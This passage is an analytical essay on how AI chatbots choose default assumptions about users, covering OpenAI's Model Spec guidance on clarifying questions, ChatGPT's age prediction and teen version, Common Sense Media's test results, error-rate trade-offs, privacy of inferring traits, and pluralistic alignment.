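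For missing facts, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the cost of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. Unless a wrong assumption would be too costly or the request is too unclear, they should attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. This is an informal version of the calculation above, and the examples in the document apply it in quite different ways:

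- A user asks about colleges in Rochester. The model should assume Rochester, New York, say so, and offer to correct it. Asking which Rochester the user means counts as a mistake.
- A user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should ask for the name of the medication and not guess that it is ibuprofen.
- A user asks whether the tooth fairy is real. The model should hedge, because a child might be asking or listening.
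- A user asks what to discuss with their nurse. The model should not call the nurse "her".

So OpenAI uses the likeliest reading for Rochester, no default for the pill, and something close to the most vulnerable plausible user for the tooth fairy. This is reasonable because some wrong guesses do more harm than others. Guessing the wrong Rochester wastes a few seconds, while guessing the wrong pill could poison someone. An adult who gets a coy answer about the tooth fairy loses almost nothing. The nurse example shows that some assumptions are unnecessary, since the answer is just as useful without a gendered pronoun, even though most nurses are women.

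The sore calf case is more like the pill case than the Rochester one, so the guidance seems to favour asking a question. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The document also tells them not to express uncertainty in percentages unless someone asks. A user told that a clot is "unlikely" can't tell whether that means 2% or 7%, or which group the estimate describes.

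In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec, and it updated them for the launch of a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026. Its general approach to defaults did not change. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls defaults the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference, and concedes that a model rarely knows a user's full situation.

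Some evidence suggests that models now ask too few questions when the stakes are high. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test by an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, put the same mental health messages to ChatGPT before and after the August launch of its teen settings, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the messages called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline. Before the launch, virtually all the replies to these messages contained a question, often one that checked for immediate danger. Afterwards, 13% of the replies contained a question. The underlying model may have changed between the two tests, so the teen settings are not necessarily the cause. Asking matters because the right advice can depend on facts such as whether the user has already taken pills, and a question about that takes seconds to answer.

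### Age prediction as a default

In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI announced a default that would apply to a very large number of people. Users would get the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever OpenAI was not confident about their age or had incomplete information. Adults could leave that version by proving their age. OpenAI said that it ranked teen safety above privacy and freedom where they conflict.

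ChatGPT's age prediction system began to reach users in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says it estimates whether an account belongs to a minor from the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth, and it can change, so the system may move an adult's account to the teen version after months of ordinary use.

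A misclassified adult can verify their age through Persona, an outside company, usually with a live selfie or a government ID. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. In January OpenAI promised that misclassified adults would always have a fast way to verify their age. By November 2026, according to the help page, verification was not available for every account, although adults reclassified by an updated prediction could still use it at any time.

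Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a separate teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The teen version reduces exposure to content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and extreme dieting, and steers homework questions towards step-by-step tutoring.

Deciding whether to apply teen protections has the same structure as deciding whether to scan a calf. Here p is the probability that a user is a minor, B is the benefit of protecting a minor, and H is the harm of restricting an adult. The Decoder reports that about 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, and by September 2026 OpenAI was claiming more than a billion weekly users, so the base rate is roughly 10%. If B is nine times H, the threshold is also 10%, and a user about whom nothing is known is a borderline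 case. If B is 20 times H, the threshold falls below 5%, and every such user should start in the teen version.

OpenAI evidently doesn't go that far, because people who register as adults start in the adult version without proving their age. It promises to take the safer route when it is "not confident", but this means little because its announcements don't say how confident it must be. They don't give error rates either.

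The only published error rate comes from the press. Sherwood News, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The figure emerged from internal disputes over a planned "adult mode", which OpenAI has postponed, and it predates the teen version. At that rate, 12 million of every 100 million minors would get the wrong version. For adults classified as minors, there are only anecdotes, such as the complaints in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring*.

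The missing error rate for adults matters a great deal because adults outnumber minors by about nine to one. If the system misclassified 5% of 900 million adults, 45 million of them would join 88 million correctly identified minors, and about a third of the people in the teen version would be adults. Suppose OpenAI could halve the number of missed minors, from 12 million to 6 million, but only by raising the error rate for adults from 5% to 12%. That would restrict 63 million more adults to protect 6 million more minors, so it would be worth doing only if missing a minor were more than 10.5 times as bad as restricting an adult.

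The selfie check makes caution easier to defend. An adult mistakenly placed in the under-18 version can usually use it to get out, which reduces H, whereas a 14-year-old with an adult account has little reason to report the mistake. But the check helps only adults who are willing to submit a photo of their face. OpenAI acknowledged the loss of privacy when it announced the plan, calling it a "privacy compromise for adults" and "a worthy tradeoff", according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

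The case for caution also depends on the teen version being safer for teens. In Common Sense Media's test, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline when one was warranted fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it, while the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The testers also detected no difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds. "Under 18" is a broad reference class, and a default that suits one of these ages may be wrong for the other.

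### Guessing a group from indirect signs

Common Sense Media also tested whether ChatGPT would notice that an adult account belonged to a child. Its testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote as young adolescents, sending about 1,000 messages over seven days about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some of the messages stated that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this and sometimes repeated the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

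A week of simulated use on a few accounts can't establish an error rate, and the system may need longer to change its estimate. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a policy of taking the safer route when in doubt, because the chatbot had the best evidence it was likely to get and the system that sets the protections apparently didn't act on it.

This is a failure to use what someone has openly said. Inferring someone's group from what they have not said is more controversial, partly because the inference can be wrong. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* points out that a child who shares a computer with a parent can inherit an adult profile, which makes the system confidently wrong. In the sore calf case, a sign of someone's group would have to be more than four times as common among high-risk users as among low-risk ones to change the advice from waiting to a scan. A writing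 style that identified the right group 75% of the time would be much better than chance but would not change the advice.

These errors also affect the same people repeatedly. An adult who went back to school and asks for help with algebra every afternoon resembles a teenager on several of OpenAI's signals. Someone at the Cosmos Club misjudged John Hope Franklin in a similar way. People can correct a wrong answer they gave to a question, but they may never find out that a system has silently misjudged them.

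Guessing a user's traits also raises a privacy problem. A user who asks about a sore calf has not agreed to let a company work out their age, income or ethnicity from the way they write. The objection applies even when the guess is right, and may be stronger then, because a correct guess can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. OpenAI lets users opt out of age prediction, but only if they verify their age.

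Refusing to infer anything also causes problems, because the aid then applies its default assumptions to everyone. If someone describes a fever in Swahili and mentions a clinic in Nairobi, a chatbot that ignored both clues would presumably fall back on whatever population dominates its training text. It would avoid a stereotype about Kenyans but treat the user as an American. Asking directly is more respectful, but a question about ethnicity or immigration status can be more intrusive than a guess from context, and some people will stop using a service that asks it.

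Whether a chatbot should infer something from a detail about a user depends largely on what the inference is for and how directly the detail bears on it. Where someone lives affects which infections they are likely to have, so a chatbot can use a city the user mentioned without concluding anything about their character. Guessing from a name that a user comes from a country with few hip fractures is much weaker, for the same reasons that it was hard to choose a fracture score for an immigrant. The name doesn't reveal where the person grew up, and the chatbot could find out with a short question.

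### Whose judgments serve as the default

Even when the user's group is known, someone's judgments have to set the default threshold. In pilot studies for the Model Spec, OpenAI had about 1,000 people review its models' behaviour and proposed rules. It used some of their responses but acknowledged that the responses did not yet reflect a broad range of views. A thousand people are enough to estimate users' average opinion only if they are a random sample of users.

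Research on pluralistic alignment is about how one model can serve people who disagree about how it should behave. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model adopts a particular perspective on request. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

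For the sore calf, the first kind would explain that some people with this risk would get a scan today and others would wait. The second would ask or be told how cautious the user is. The third, a distributional model, suits predicting a survey but not giving advice. If 60% of the public would want a scan at a given risk, it would recommend one to 60% of identical users, chosen at random. Someone must also still decide whose opinions it should reproduce, which was the original difficulty.

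The case for reflecting people's differing views is much stronger for the threshold at which an aid advises action than for the probability it estimates. People can reasonably differ about how bad a wasted afternoon is compared with a missed clot. Whether the risk after an operation is 2% or 12% is a question of fact, and a model that averaged people's answers would be badly calibrated. A developer who collects ratings of whole answers can't easily separate raters' preferences from their beliefs about the risk.

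The three approaches also require different amounts of effort from the user. Explaining the range of answers leaves the decision to someone who may have asked because they wanted help making it. A sensible compromise is to recommend what suits a typical person and mention the alternative when the risk is close enough to the threshold for reasonable people to disagree.

### Letting users see and change the assumption

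OpenAI argues in its account of the Model Spec that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. Its age setting partly follows this principle. Users can see whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18, but they can't edit their date of birth there. This restriction makes sense because a 14-year-old who wants the adult version would change the year.

That reason seldom applies to medical advice. Someone who asks about their own calf has good reason to describe themselves correctly, so they should be able to correct the chatbot's assumption as easily as a doctor picks a country in FRAX. But a person who wants a particular drug may claim whatever history gets it recommended, and a worried person may keep changing the details until the answer is reassuring. The South London man whose father lived to 120 might well choose "people from long-lived families"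 as his group, whether or not it predicted his heart attack risk any better. It would be safer to let users correct facts about themselves but let the system choose which facts count, since it can at least explain its choice.

An assumption is worth stating if a plausible alternative would change the advice, which is also the test for asking a clarifying question. A reply about a sore calf rests on guesses about age, sex, country, medication and much else, but most of them make no difference, and listing them all would make the answer unreadable. One sentence about operations and time in bed is enough. The user then knows what the answer depends on, even if they never reply.

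The system must also use the assumption it displays. Common Sense Media warns that parents who see ChatGPT address their child as a 13-year-old may conclude that the teen protections are on, but the organization's tests found that they were off. In that case, showing the assumption would be worse than hiding it.
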